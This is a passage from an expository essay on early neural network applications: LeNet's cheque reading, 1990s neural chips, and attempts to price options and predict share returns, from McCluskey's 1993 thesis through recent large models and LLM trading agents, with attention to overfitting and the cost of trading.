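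That cost mattered to banks, which wanted machines to read the amounts on cheques. The system that LeCun and colleagues describe first looks for places on the cheque where the amount might be. It cuts the writing there into pieces in many different ways, and LeNet-5 scores each piece as one of 95 characters or as a non-character. The system picks the best-scoring sequence that forms a valid amount. For this job, the group first trained the network on 500,000 images of characters and later on pieces of real cheques.

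Banks considered such a reader worth buying if it read at least half of all cheques correctly and misread no more than 1%, with people handling the rest. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, the new system read 82% correctly, misread 1% and rejected 17%. Its predecessor had read 68% correctly at the same error rate. The group credited a bigger network, more data and better use of the rules for how people write amounts, so the gain did not come from computing alone.

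The company NCR built the system into its cheque-reading machines, and banks began using it in June 1996. The 1998 article gives the volume as millions of cheques per month in one place and millions per day in others. LeCun later estimated that the system read between 10% and 20% of all US cheques by the late 1990s. The range is wide and LeCun helped to build the system, but even 10% would make it a major commercial use of neural networks.

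### Small images, hand-made inputs and short runs

Convolution was only one way these groups kept their training runs down to days. The digits on the envelopes measured about 40 × 60 pixels, and the Bell Labs group shrank them to 16 × 16, about a ninth as many pixels, before feeding them to the network. The amount of arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the area of the image, so a run that took three days could have taken nearly four weeks with full-size digits.

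Hand-made inputs also save computing, because people do part of the network's work in advance. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes the first Bell Labs zip-code reader, which combined classical image processing with a neural network. Its designers set the first few layers of connections by hand, so only the later ones had to learn. The 1989 networks learned every layer from the images. Tesauro, by contrast, added hand-made inputs to a network that had started without them. The network's score against Gammontool rose from 66.2% to 73%, but the new version also had twice as many hidden units and trained on 50% more games, so the inputs account for only part of the gain.

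Researchers also stopped training after relatively few passes through the data. Le Cun and colleagues thought 30 passes were enough because real digits are so repetitive. With repetitive data, training is much faster if the weights change after every image instead of once at the end of each pass, because each pass then makes thousands of small corrections. LeNet-5's training ran for 20 passes, but its error on new digits settled after about ten, so stopping there would have halved the training time.

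### The neural network chips of the 1990s

Because workstations were slow, other engineers tried building chips for neural networks. Intel announced the ETANN (Electrically Trainable Analog Neural Network) in 1989, with 64 neurons and 10,240 connections. An analog chip represents numbers as voltages and currents. Each connection multiplies its input by its weight to produce a current. All the connections do this at once, and their currents add up on a shared wire. A PC controlled the training through separate equipment. According to WikiChip, Intel's board could link up to eight chips. Few buyers found a use for them. The Computer History Museum quotes the columnist John C. Dvorak, who wrote, "Nobody at Intel knows what to make of this thing," and mentions one attempt to build a missile seeker.

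Adaptive Solutions built a digital machine called CNAPS. Each of its chips held 64 small processors, and a single controller sent the same command to every processor, according to the blog Computer Architecture Today. This suited neural networks well, because every unit in a layer does the same calculation with different weights. Four chips could work on 256 units at a time, and buyers could add more chips for more speed.

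Bell Labs made a series of neural network chips. *Analog CMOS Neural Network with 32k Connections and a Programmable Architecture* (1990) presents one with 256 neurons and 128 connections per neuron, which handled over 100 billion connections per second. It reached that speed by using very coarse weights, with only two possible values in the basic version. Bell Labs designed a closely related chip, ANNA, for convolutional networks. ANNA had 64 neurons with 64 weights each, and it stored each weight with 6 bits, or 64 possible values, and each neuron's output with 3 bits.

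ANNA's peak speed was 4 billion multiplications and additions per second. LeCun reports that in practice it ran a network with 130,000 connections in about a thousandth of a second, or 130 million connections per second, which is about 3% of the peak. This was still about 500 times as fast as the best workstations of the time, with similar accuracy on zip codes. The comparison implies that a workstation ran at about 520,000 FLOP/s, which falls between the estimates for the two training runs of 1989. But ANNA could only speed up the running of a finished network, because its weights could take only 64 values, too few for the tiny changes that backpropagation makes.

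Two of the Bell Labs chips came close to commercial use in reading envelopes and cheques. The group then dropped them for software on digital signal processors, which are programmable chips that do fast arithmetic on sound and images. LeCun concluded that the performance of the whole system matters much more than raw speed. For example, the group's zip-code reader, which used a signal processor and a camera, read 10 to 12 digits per second. The network alone could have handled more than 30, but resizing the images took most of the time. Even a special chip that cut the network's time to zero would have raised the reader's speed only from about 11 digits per second to about 17.

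Within two years of ANNA, engineers could also run convolutional networks just as fast on chips with user-reconfigurable wiring. In 1998 LeCun and colleagues wrote that progress in mainstream computers was making special chips obsolete. Yet the processor that trained LeNet-5 sustained only 10 to 14 million FLOP/s, while ANNA's 130 million connections per second correspond to 260 million FLOP/s. General processors therefore displaced special chips before an ordinary server processor had matched ANNA's speed on this kind of work. They were fast enough for the job, and a programmer could change the network without a new chip. LeCun gives similar reasons, wide availability and easy programming, for the later success of graphics processors.

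## What did neural networks gain in finance in the 1980s and 1990s?

Financial neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s did well at tasks such as pricing options, where the answer depends mostly on facts that anyone can look up. Attempts to predict share prices produced some spectacular figures but little dependable profit. Researchers trained these networks on ordinary workstations and personal computers, and many of the networks were much smaller than the ones that read digits.

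### The search for non-linear patterns

Most economic forecasts were linear, which means that a given change in one input always changed the forecast by the same amount, whatever the other inputs were. But the effect of a one-point fall in interest rates on share prices may depend on whether the economy is growing or shrinking. A network with hidden units can learn combinations like this, as it can learn XOR, without anyone having to guess them in advance.

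White (1988), in *Economic prediction using neural networks*, searched for "nonlinear regularities" in the daily returns (percentage price changes) of IBM shares. Much of the paper, an early report from an ongoing project, concerned method. White found that working with economic data required changes to the standard learning techniques and more use of statistical inference (methods for judging whether a pattern could be due to chance). Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, studied a formal test of whether adding hidden units to a linear network would improve it.

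Many economists expected the search for patterns in prices to fail. If a pattern existed, traders would buy before each predicted rise, and their buying would push prices up early until the pattern disappeared. A network also has little data to learn from. In *Noisy Time Series Prediction using a Recurrent Neural Network and Grammatical Inference*, Giles, Lawrence and Tsoi (2001) list small samples, high noise and changing behaviour among the difficulties of financial forecasting. The Bell Labs group could collect more digits, but a market produces only 52 weekly closing prices a year, and older prices may no longer be relevant.

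### Learning to price options

A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, the strike price, at a later date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for an option's value. It uses the share price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how strongly its price fluctuates), and it assumes that share prices follow a particular kind of random movement. In *A Nonparametric Approach to Pricing and Hedging Derivative Securities via Learning Networks* (1994), Hutchinson, Lo and Poggio tested whether a network could learn option prices from examples, without that assumption.

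Hutchinson and colleagues first simulated two years of daily prices for a share that started at $50, and used the Black-Scholes formula to price the options on it. Each of their ten training sets held about 6,000 option prices. They gave the networks two inputs, the share price divided by the strike price and the time left until the option expired. They left out the interest rate and the volatility because both stayed constant. A network with one layer of four hidden units had only 17 weights, so one pass through the data took about 600,000 FLOP. The SPARCstation 1 that trained the larger zip-code reader could do that in about a second. Hutchinson and colleagues also tried a radial basis function network, whose hidden units respond to the distance between the input and a stored point.

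The radial network explained 99.95% of the variation in new option prices. But two straight lines, one for options with a strike price below the share price and one for the rest, explained 99.27%, so this measure hardly distinguishes between the methods.

Hedging is a harder test. Someone who sells a call option loses money if the share price rises, and can offset the loss by holding some of the shares. The right number of shares is the slope of the option's price with respect to the share price, and it changes as the share price moves. Hutchinson and colleagues adjusted the holding once a day until the option expired, then measured how far the gains and losses were from cancelling out. These are their results over 500 simulations for a three-month option with a strike price of $50, which was worth about $2.29:

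| Pricing method | Typical hedging error | Simulations in which it beat Black-Scholes |
|---|---|---|
| Black-Scholes formula | $0.21 | – |
| Radial basis function network | $0.30 | 36% |
| Network with four ordinary hidden units | $0.37 | 27% |
| Two straight lines | $1.05 | 10% |
| One straight line | $1.70 | 7% |

The formula was bound to do well, since it had generated the prices. It had an error only because it assumes continuous adjustment, while the simulated seller adjusted once a day. The radial network came fairly close, with less than a third of the error of the two straight lines. The networks learned the strong non-linear pattern in these data, which contained no noise.

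Hutchinson and colleagues then used real prices of options on S&P 500 futures from 1987 to 1991. (The S&P 500 is an index of the shares of 500 large US companies, and a future is a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.) They divided the five years into ten half-years, trained a network on each of the first nine and tested it on the half-year that followed. In many cases the network did better than the original Black-Scholes formula, but the researchers said practitioners generally no longer used that version. A network also needs thousands of past prices, so it is unsuitable for rarely traded options.

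An option's value today follows closely from today's share price, so the data contain a strong signal for pricing it. Pricing the option doesn't require knowing tomorrow's share price.

### Bankruptcies and card fraud

*Primer on Using Neural Networks for Forecasting Market Variables* (Hamid, 2004) lists about 100 studies of neural networks in economics and finance, about 20% of them on companies in financial distress and about 12% on share prices or indices. Several studies found networks better than standard statistical methods at predicting business failures, while others found the two about equally accurate. In a 1994 study, several networks fitted the data very well but did not predict takeover targets significantly better than logistic regression, a standard linear method for yes-or-no outcomes.

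Hamid's list also includes credit card fraud, which HNC's commercial system Falcon detected. A card company eventually finds out which payments were fraudulent, so, as with reading zip codes, it can collect large numbers of examples with known answers. Criminals change their methods, but fraud doesn't vanish once a network has learned to spot it, whereas a pattern in share prices may.

### McCluskey's sunspots

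*Feedforward and Recurrent Neural Networks and Genetic Programs* (McCluskey, 1993), a master's thesis from Brown University, gives an unusually full record of an attempt to predict the market, including both failures and successes. McCluskey first tested his networks on the yearly number of sunspots, training them on the years 1700 to 1920 and predicting 1921 to 1979.

McCluskey measured error as a share of the variance, so 0 is a perfect forecast and 1 is no better than always predicting the average. His best run with ordinary backpropagation scored 0.173, using a network with eight hidden units and a window of the previous 12 years as inputs. Recurrent networks, which feed some of their own outputs back in as inputs, can in principle retain information about earlier years without such a window. He found that the window helped more than recurrence did.

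Training took between about 27 minutes and four and a half hours on a Sun SPARC 1 workstation. The backpropagation run took 50 minutes. At the speed the Bell Labs group got from the same model of workstation, that is about 2 × 10⁹ FLOP, or a thirtieth of the training compute of the first zip-code reader. The experiments used more compute in total, because one type of recurrent network needed a lot of trial and error before it gave reasonable results in less than a day of processor time.

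The sunspot results also show how much the best run can overstate a method's accuracy. McCluskey took the 0.173 from the best of several runs, at the point when its error on the test years was lowest. When he later averaged five runs of the same kind, the error was 0.308.

### Weekly share prices

McCluskey gave his networks either 31 indicators calculated from market and economic data or five broader scores that combined them. The networks predicted how the S&P 500 would change over the next week and, in most tests, over the next two and four weeks. A simulated investor put all the money into the index if the forecast for the coming week was a rise, and sold the index short (a bet that prices will drop) if it was a fall.

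He divided the period from November 1979 to April 1993 into five equal parts, trained each network on four of them and tested it on the fifth. He did this five times, so that each part served once as the test. The table gives average yearly returns before trading costs:

| Method | In training | In tests |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the index throughout | 15.3% | 15.75% |
| Single-layer linear network, five scores | 38.2% | 15.34% |
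| Backpropagation, four hidden units, 31 indicators | 38.3% | 10.52% |
| Best recurrent network, five scores | 21.9% | 24.55% |
| Rule written by hand | 27.3% | 28.03% |

The backpropagation network earned 38% a year on weeks it had seen and about 10% on weeks it had not, so most of what it had learned was noise. McCluskey explains why with a theorem. Call a rule bad if it is wrong more than a fraction e of the time. If there are r possible rules and m examples, then

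chance that some bad rule fits every example < r × (1 − e)^m

His networks trained on about 560 weeks. With e at 10%, the last factor is 0.9 to the power 560, or about 2 × 10⁻²⁶, so a single bad rule has practically no chance of fitting all 560 weeks. But a network with 31 inputs and four hidden units has about 130 weights. If each weight could take only ten values, there would be 10¹³⁰ possible rules, and the theorem would give no guarantee. It would give none even for a network with 26 such weights.

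The hand-written rule was a weighted average of the same 31 indicators. McCluskey set its weights by trial and error on the whole period, so its 28.03% is not an out-of-sample result, meaning one from data that played no part in building or choosing the model. He wrote that it was unclear whether to compare the rule with the networks' test results or their training results. Several networks earned well over 28% in training.

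These networks showed little sign of finding the hoped-for non-linear patterns. The single-layer network did about as well as backpropagation, which McCluskey took as strong evidence that the hidden layers added nothing useful. Training mainly found direct links between single indicators and the index. Networks given only past prices, or only raw data, learned to hold the index all the time because the only pattern they found was that shares tend to rise.

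Another of his designs failed on a problem similar to XOR. He wanted a network to predict the profit from a forecast and an investment. Holding shares makes money when the market rises, and betting against the market makes money when it falls, so the profit depends on whether the forecast and the investment agree. Hidden units can represent this relationship, but every run got stuck in the local minimum of always holding shares, which was nearly as profitable and much easier to learn.

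### Picking the best of 34

The best recurrent network beat the index by almost nine percentage points a year, but only 15 of the 34 network configurations in McCluskey's table for 1979 to 1993 beat it at all. The configurations had different designs and inputs, and their average test return was about 15.5%, slightly below the index.

The returns of the 34 configurations had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3.5 points. If luck alone caused this spread, the best of the 34 would typically reach about 23%. The actual best was 24.55%.

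That network also beat the index in all five test periods. A network with an even chance of beating the index in each period would have a 1 in 32 chance of doing so in all five, so about one of the 34 networks should have done it by luck, and exactly one did. This calculation assumes the networks were independent, but they weren't, because they all used the same 13 years of prices.

It is fairer to choose a network without looking at the period used to test it. One can pick the configuration with the best average return over four of McCluskey's five periods, record its return in the fifth, and repeat this with each period left out in turn. By his figures, an investor who chose this way would have earned 20.4% a year. Choosing the network in hindsight therefore accounts for about four of the best network's nine points.

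The remaining lead of almost five points is not clear evidence of skill either. McCluskey chose the indicators in the early 1990s, when he already knew roughly how well they had worked. He points out that people may pick an indicator from many candidates simply because it has worked by chance, and gives the example of one based on the Super Bowl, the American football final, whose excellent record must be an accident. He also tried other forecast lengths and trading rules that he didn't think worth reporting in detail, so he made more than 34 attempts.

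McCluskey could not explain why this type of recurrent network did so well with the five scores. His best guess was that he had stopped training early, which left the network close to an arbitrary weighting of sensible inputs. The low training return of 21.9% fits that guess.

### The cost of trading

All of these returns ignore commissions. McCluskey found that a 0.1% commission cut the best runs' returns by about 5 percentage points a year, and a 1% commission cut them by about 10. The best network's return would fall to about 19.5% with the lower commission and to about 14.5% with the higher one, which is less than the index earned. Someone who holds the index pays almost no commission. Even the 0.1% commission would have wiped out the lead of the investor who chose networks fairly.

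Such a small commission cost so much because the networks switched positions often. Switching from fully invested to fully short means selling the whole holding and then selling the same amount again, so a 0.1% commission costs 0.2% of the money. A loss of 5 percentage points a year corresponds to 25 switches, or one every two weeks. Choosing between the two positions at random each week would produce about as many. The higher commission did not cost ten times as much, presumably because McCluskey's program avoided trades whose expected gain was smaller than their cost.

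These costs matter most when forecasts are weak. Suppose the index moves by 1.5% in a typical week and a network predicts the direction correctly 55% of the time. Trading on its forecasts gains 1.5% in 55 weeks out of 100 and loses 1.5% in the other 45, for an average gain of 0.15% a week, or about 8% a year. Switching positions every second week at a 0.1% commission would use up about 5 of those 8 percentage points. At a 1% commission, it would cost 52 points a year.

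McCluskey tried to make his networks trade less by smoothing their decisions over several weeks. Enough smoothing to save much in commissions made them react too slowly to signs of a crash. Some of the weakest networks did slightly better with commissions than without. They had probably been trading at random, and the commissions kept them closer to holding the index.

### Noise and running time

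McCluskey concluded that neural networks do well on moderately noisy series such as sunspots but "generalize quite poorly" on weekly share indices, because the indices have a low signal-to-noise ratio. He thought that too many rules fitted the market's past, many of them only by accident.

He had hoped that more history would help, since a short record leaves out rare events such as the crash of 1929 to 1932. In tests, six networks he trained on data going back to 1928 earned an average of 10.9% a year, also before commissions, compared with 9.84% for the index. Only ten of his raw data series went back further than 1945, so the comparison is weak evidence of how much a complete record would have helped.

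McCluskey also tried genetic programming, in which a computer starts with a population of formulas, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to make the next generation. Computing time limited these tests. Even the shortest took well over an hour, and he wrote that he could not make them as large or varied as he had hoped.

McCluskey's own figures give some reason to doubt that a larger search would have helped. Most runs had three generations of 50 formulas, while his last set had ten generations of 100, about seven times as many formulas. With the larger search, the average return in training rose from 27.7% to 30.3%, but the return in tests fell from 18.36% to 16.04%. The drop in tests is small enough to be luck, and he changed other settings as well. Still, a larger search has more chances to find a formula that fits the noise.

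### How a network can be right 93.3% of the time

By the late 1990s an individual could buy neural network software and train a network on a personal computer in minutes. *Forecasting Financial Markets Using Neural Networks* (Kutsurelis, 1998), a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes a network trained in 74 seconds on two years of S&P 500 data. The thesis reports that the network had a 93.3% probability of correctly predicting a market rise and an 88.07% probability of correctly predicting a fall.

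The network predicted how much the index would change over the next ten trading days. Kutsurelis held out every fifth day for testing and trained on the days in between. But ten-day periods that start one trading day apart share nine of their ten days. For almost every test day, the training data therefore included two nearly identical answers, one from the day before and one from the day after.

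The network could find those answers because its inputs, such as price levels and a 30-day average of trading volume, hardly change from one day to the next. It had about 50 hidden units and several hundred weights, more than the number of training days, so it had plenty of capacity to memorize the answers.

If daily price changes were entirely random, a forecaster could still score well by pure copying. Predicting each ten-day change by averaging the ten-day changes that start one day earlier and one day later would get the direction right about 90% of the time, with no ability to see the future. Kutsurelis's network was right on 89 of 97 test days, or 92%. This copying would be impossible in real trading, because the neighbouring ten-day changes are not yet known when the forecast is made.

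The rising market made the task easier still. Always predicting a rise would have been right in about 70 of the 97 test periods. Kutsurelis also fitted a linear regression with five inputs, which did no better, with 68 correct predictions. A formula with six adjustable numbers can't memorize individual days, so this result fits the idea that the network's advantage came from copying.

Two further choices favoured the network, because both used the test data to build the model. The software saved the weights that gave the lowest error on the test days, and Kutsurelis chose the sixth version of the network after comparing test results.

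A sound version of the experiment would train the network on the earlier part of the record, skip ten days so that no periods overlap, and test it once on the later data. Kutsurelis recommended testing his models on historical data under real trading conditions and warned investors not to follow a network blindly.

### Fund managers

Managing real money is a stricter test, because a manager can't train a network on next year's prices. At the end of the 1990s, the trade publication InvestmentNews reported the results of several managers who used neural networks. One was Bradley Lewis, who began using the networks to run Fidelity's Stock Selector fund in 1991.

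| Fund or firm | Period | Return | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity Stock Selector | 1991 | 45.95% | about 31% |
| Fidelity Stock Selector | 1998 | 14.7% | 28.6% |
| Fidelity Disciplined Equity (also run by Lewis) | 1991 | 36.3% | about 31% |
| Fidelity Disciplined Equity | 1998 | 21.8% | 28.6% |
| NeuWorld Financial | Five years to the end of 1998 | 68% in total | 141% in total |
| LBS Capital Management | Eight years | 20% a year | 24.5% a year |

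Lewis's first year was excellent, but one good year is weak evidence when many managers are trying different methods, just as the best result from 34 networks is weak evidence. The longer records fell short of their benchmarks. NeuWorld's 68% return works out to about 11% a year, while its benchmark earned about 19% a year. A dollar invested in LBS's main portfolio would have grown to about $4.30 after eight years, compared with about $5.80 in the benchmark.

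None of these figures isolates the networks' contribution. LBS combined its network with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. NeuWorld blamed its results on a research and development period that had only just ended, and said its revised networks had gained about 12% so far in 1999 while the benchmark had barely moved. That is too short a period to outweigh five years of results. InvestmentNews judged the evidence for investing by artificial intelligence "thin to non-existent".

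A lack of computing power does not seem to have held NeuWorld back. Its program ran on a standard personal computer, used 116 variables and followed 4,000 securities, whereas one of its managers said a human analyst could thoroughly study about 35 a month. Michael Stolper, an investment consultant, told InvestmentNews that in his experience the ability to handle more variables had not led to better decisions.

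The Prediction Company is harder to assess. Physicists including Doyne Farmer and Norman Packard founded it in Santa Fe, New Mexico. The two men had earlier built computers into shoes to predict roughly where a roulette ball would land. They believed that markets, too, are mostly unpredictable but contain short-lived "pockets of predictability", and Farmer argued that even a small edge can earn a lot of money.

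In *Cracking Wall Street*, Kelly quotes Packard as saying, "We are using every method we can find." The company tried many pattern-finding techniques on its data and kept refining the ones that showed any promise, so any profits it made can't be credited to neural networks in particular.

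## Has far more computing made neural networks better at predicting markets?

More computing has improved forecasts of share prices only slightly, and trading costs can cancel much of the gain. Finance is a useful test because the task has hardly changed since White studied IBM's daily returns in 1988, while the computing available to researchers has grown enormously. If computing alone made neural networks more capable, forecasts of returns should have improved as much as image recognition has.

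### Thirty thousand shares

Most recent work starts from a comparison in *Empirical Asset Pricing via Machine Learning* (Gu, Kelly and Xiu, 2020), which used the monthly returns of nearly 30,000 US shares from 1957 to 2016. For each share and month, the networks received 920 inputs: 94 facts about the company, the same 94 multiplied by each of eight economic indicators, and 74 industry markers. The test period was 1987 to 2016.

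Gu and colleagues measured how much of the variation in returns each method explained. Always predicting a return of zero scores 0%, and less accurate forecasts score below zero.

| Method | Monthly variation explained in tests |
|---|---|
| Linear regression, all inputs | −3.46% |
| Linear regression, three inputs | 0.16% |
| Network with one hidden layer | 0.33% |
| Network with two hidden layers | 0.39% |
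| Network with three hidden layers | 0.40% |
| Network with four hidden layers | 0.39% |
| Network with five hidden layers | 0.36% |

The network with three hidden layers did best, though the differences between the deeper networks were tiny. Gu and colleagues thought further depth did not help because data were scarce and the signal-to-noise ratio was low. The first layer had 920 × 32 = 29,440 weights and the later ones added only a few hundred, so the best network had about half as many weights as LeNet-5 in 1998.

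Forecasts that explain 0.4% of the variation can still be worth money to someone who applies them to thousands of shares. Gu and colleagues simulated buying the tenth of shares with the highest forecast returns and selling short the tenth with the lowest. Before trading costs, their best network portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 1.35, more than double that of a leading regression-based strategy. The Sharpe ratio is the average yearly return above the interest on cash, divided by the standard deviation of yearly returns.

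### Twelve months of data and 12,000 weights

Malamud, Kelly and Zhou (2024), in *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction*, argued that forecasters should use far larger models, with more parameters (adjustable weights) than observations. In a 2025 lecture, *The Virtue of Complexity*, the economist Bryan Kelly advised, "Use the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of parameters. Kelly works at Yale University and at AQR, an investment firm that may use similar techniques.

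Their main test predicts next month's return on a broad index of US shares from 15 indicators, such as inflation and the dividend yield. The computer multiplies the indicators by random numbers, adds the results and takes the sine of the sum to produce a feature. It repeats this with new random numbers to produce up to 12,000 features. Training adjusts only the weights on the features, much as in Rosenblatt's perceptron. The model is trained on the latest 12 months of data and forecasts the next month. The process then moves forward a month and repeats, using data from 1926 to 2020.

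Forecasts are worst when a model has exactly as many weights as observations, although textbook statistics would lead one to expect very poor forecasts from 12,000 weights and 12 observations. For example, if a model with one feature is trained on a single month in which the feature was 0.1 and the return was 2%, the only weight that fits is 20. If the feature is 1 the next month, the model forecasts a return of 20%.

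If we add a second feature, which was 1 in the training month, many pairs of weights fit exactly, and the method picks the pair with the smallest sum of squares, about 0.2 and 1.98. If both features are 1 in the next month, the forecast is a much more sensible 2.2%. Extra features make the forecasts less extreme even though the model still fits its training data perfectly. They also let the model approximate complicated relationships more closely. In the theory of Malamud and colleagues, these two effects together make the Sharpe ratio rise with the number of features. In Kelly's data, the largest models reached a Sharpe ratio of about 0.4.

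Making a model large in this way takes little computing. With only 12 training months, the computer can solve for the weights using a 12 × 12 table of comparisons between months, which takes a few million FLOP. One pass through the whole record takes roughly 5 × 10⁹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the training compute of the 1989 zip-code reader. The SPARCstation of that year could have finished the pass in about two hours. Averaging over 1,000 sets of random numbers, as Malamud and colleagues did, takes 1,000 times as much computing, or about twice the training compute of LeNet-5.

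### What did the large model learn?

The claim quickly drew opposition, with at least six critical papers by August 2025, according to *Wall Street Is Too Complex to Be Left to Humans*, an opinion column (Brown, 2025). In *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, Nagel (2025) made the most detailed objection, asking what the 12,000 weights do.

When a regression of this kind has more weights than observations, its forecast is a weighted average of the returns in its training data. A past month gets more weight if its indicators resemble today's. Most of the 15 indicators change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. The forecast then amounts to a bet that recent gains or losses will continue, which traders call momentum. When the indicators fluctuate sharply, even recent months are less similar to the present, and the bets are smaller.

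Nagel imitated this behaviour with a fixed rule that involves no learning. It gives the latest month's return a weight of 12/78, the one before 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, then divides the sum by the recent variance of the indicators. Both the simple rule and the large model beat the index after adjustment for market risk. The simple rule's excess return was 3.7 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation), compared with 2.4 times for the large model. After Nagel accounted for the simple rule's returns, only about a third of the large model's excess return remained, too little to distinguish from luck.

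Nagel then altered the historical returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. The large model still followed a momentum strategy and lost money, whereas a model that learned from its data would have reversed its strategy. He also scrambled the indicators so that they lost most of their predictive content but changed just as slowly as before. The model earned nearly the same excess return as it had with the original indicators.

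Other critics questioned how Malamud and colleagues averaged results over 1,000 sets of random numbers. Nagel reports that Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts first and found that larger models no longer did better. Kelly and Malamud object that averaging many small models effectively creates a large one. In their longer reply, *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity* (2025), they maintain that the criticisms "ultimately have little bearing" on the theory or the findings. They also distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity.

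The mathematical result still holds after Nagel's tests, since he does not dispute that extra features can make a forecast less erratic. But his tests show that the 12-month experiment is not evidence that a huge model learned something from a year of data. The question is less settled for models that learn from thousands of shares at once, because Nagel says his argument applies only partly to them.

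### Transformers trained on prices

Kelly and his colleagues have also built a Transformer into a pricing model for individual shares, which they present as a deeper version of the same idea. Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) tested the design more broadly in *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*. They used general-purpose forecasting networks, which companies train on large collections of time series from many fields, such as electricity use and weather. The two main ones were Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM.

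The data covered daily returns over 34 years in 94 countries and regions. The benchmark was CatBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. Each day, a simulated investor bought the US shares with the best forecasts and sold short those with the worst. These are the results before trading costs when each model saw the previous 512 trading days:

| Model | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
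|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | 46.98% | 6.39 |
| Chronos (large), as released | 20.17% | 2.92 |
| Chronos (small), trained only on financial data | 36.84% | 5.42 |

After further training on financial data, the released Chronos still earned returns close to zero, with a Sharpe ratio of at most 0.07. A smaller version trained only on financial data did far better than the large general one, so what Chronos had learned from other fields was of little use here.

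More data did help in one case. Rahimikia and colleagues trained a TimesFM network with 20 million weights on global returns and data on company characteristics. It reached a Sharpe ratio of 7.62, above CatBoost's. Adding artificial series to the training data brought comparable gains. This is the best evidence in these experiments that scale can help predict returns, although the gain depended on the model and the length of history it was given.

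The models trained from scratch used only data from before each test year. The released versions of Chronos and TimesFM date from 2024, so their training data may overlap with the test years. Any overlap should have helped them, which makes their weak results more convincing.

All these portfolios traded daily, and CatBoost's 47% a year is only about 0.19% per trading day. Some models still made money with costs of 0.2%, but at 0.4% every model in the cost comparison had a negative Sharpe ratio.

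### Language models as traders

A language model can read company news as well as prices, so it might find signals that a model using only prices misses. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, gave six models $100,000 each in simulated accounts to trade 56 large US shares. They traded through the crash and recovery of 2020, the falling market of 2022, and 2026 up to 11 November. Each trade cost at least 0.05%, and the models could see each headline only after its publication time.

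None of the 91 runs showed a statistically significant profit beyond what its exposure to the market and to common investment styles would have earned. In the median run, those exposures accounted for 78% of the return. Wang also compared each decision with the same decision applied to a random share from the same sector. The average decision ranked at the 54th percentile, while chance would put it at the 50th. A simple trend-following rule made more money than any of the language models.

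Past years are a poor test of a language model because its training data may include what happened in them. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. It named the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always giving the more common direction. Of the six models tested, three had training data that ran into 2026. For the other three, 2026 is the only year without this problem. The six ranged from a small open model to mid-size commercial ones, so stronger models might do better.

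Small details in a test can also create profits that no trader could have earned. Wang tested a rule of buying a share after good company news and selling it short after bad news. When he matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. But 178 of the headlines had come out after the market closed, so those trades used prices from before the news. When he used the correct publication times, the rule lost 0.067% per trade.

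Live trials avoid both problems, because nobody can know the future. In *LiveTradeBench* (2025), language models trade US shares and bet on prediction markets as prices arrive. According to Wang, its test lasted 50 days. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that in another live trial, on shares and cryptocurrencies, the choice of language model mattered less than the design of the program around it. But luck can strongly affect the results of short trials. In Wang's simulations, two runs of the same model on the same days ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, and the gap between the best and worst models of 2026 was only 8.7 points.

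### How many years does it take to recognize skill?

Suppose a strategy has a true edge of 2% a year and its returns vary by 15% a year (one standard deviation). The average return over n years has a standard error of 15 ÷ √n. After 25 years that is 3 percentage points, which is more than the edge itself. A common standard for ruling out luck is an average at least twice its standard error:

years needed = (2 × 15 ÷ 2)² = 225

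After 225 years, a strategy with a real edge of 2% a year has about an even chance of passing the test, because its measured average is about as likely to fall below 2% as above it. An 80% chance of passing requires about 440 years of data. Using monthly data does not reduce the number of years needed, because the edge shrinks to 0.17% a month while the variation shrinks only to about 4.3%. The test then needs about 2,700 months, or 225 years.

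An investor can shorten the time needed to confirm an edge by reducing the variation in returns, for instance by offsetting general market movements. If the variation falls to 5% and the edge stays at 2%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.4 and 25 years are enough. The number of years needed is (2 ÷ Sharpe ratio)². By this rule, the daily CatBoost portfolio would need about five weeks, before costs. A 50-day live trial could confirm only a ratio of about 4.5 or more. The rule also assumes that the investor tested a single strategy, not that they picked the best of many.

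### Why a faster computer doesn't remove the limits

More computing power does not add to the market history available for training a network. The record from 1926 to 2020 has 1,140 months, which contain less information than 1,140 unrelated observations would. A dividend yield may take years to drift from high to low, so a century includes only a few full swings. Thousands of shares provide more examples, but shares tend to rise and fall together. Nagel adds that even several decades of data may be too little for a complicated model, because the number of possible combinations of indicators grows much faster than the record.

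The signal is also weak. Laguerre (2026) points out in *Is sophistication a panacea?* that forecasts of returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variation. In ordinary regression, each weight fitted to n observations adds error to new forecasts equal to roughly 1/n of the noise. If 1% of the variation in monthly returns is predictable, 11 weights fitted to 1,140 months add about as much error as the signal could remove. With handwritten digits, by contrast, the right answer is nearly always visible in the picture.

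Larger models get around this by shrinking their weights towards zero, which pulls the forecasts towards zero as well. Laguerre calculated how much shrinkage a random-feature model needs to beat a forecast of zero. A weaker signal requires more shrinkage, and below a certain amount of shrinkage the model does worse than the zero forecast however strong the signal is. If the signal weakens after training, extra features make the damage worse. A poor forecast does not prove that returns are unpredictable, because a model may not be able to learn all of their predictability from a limited sample. *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025) uses models with up to 20,000 random features to estimate a lower bound on how predictable returns are.

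A third obstacle is that patterns change, partly because people trade on them. McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 published predictors of share returns. Profits were 26% lower in the years after the original study's data ended and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the patterns were luck, and the larger drop suggests that investors had read the research. News loses its value much faster. In Wang's 2026 data, a headline's remaining effect was not measurably above zero an hour after publication. A faster computer can help a trader act on news before rivals do, but rivals can buy the same computer.

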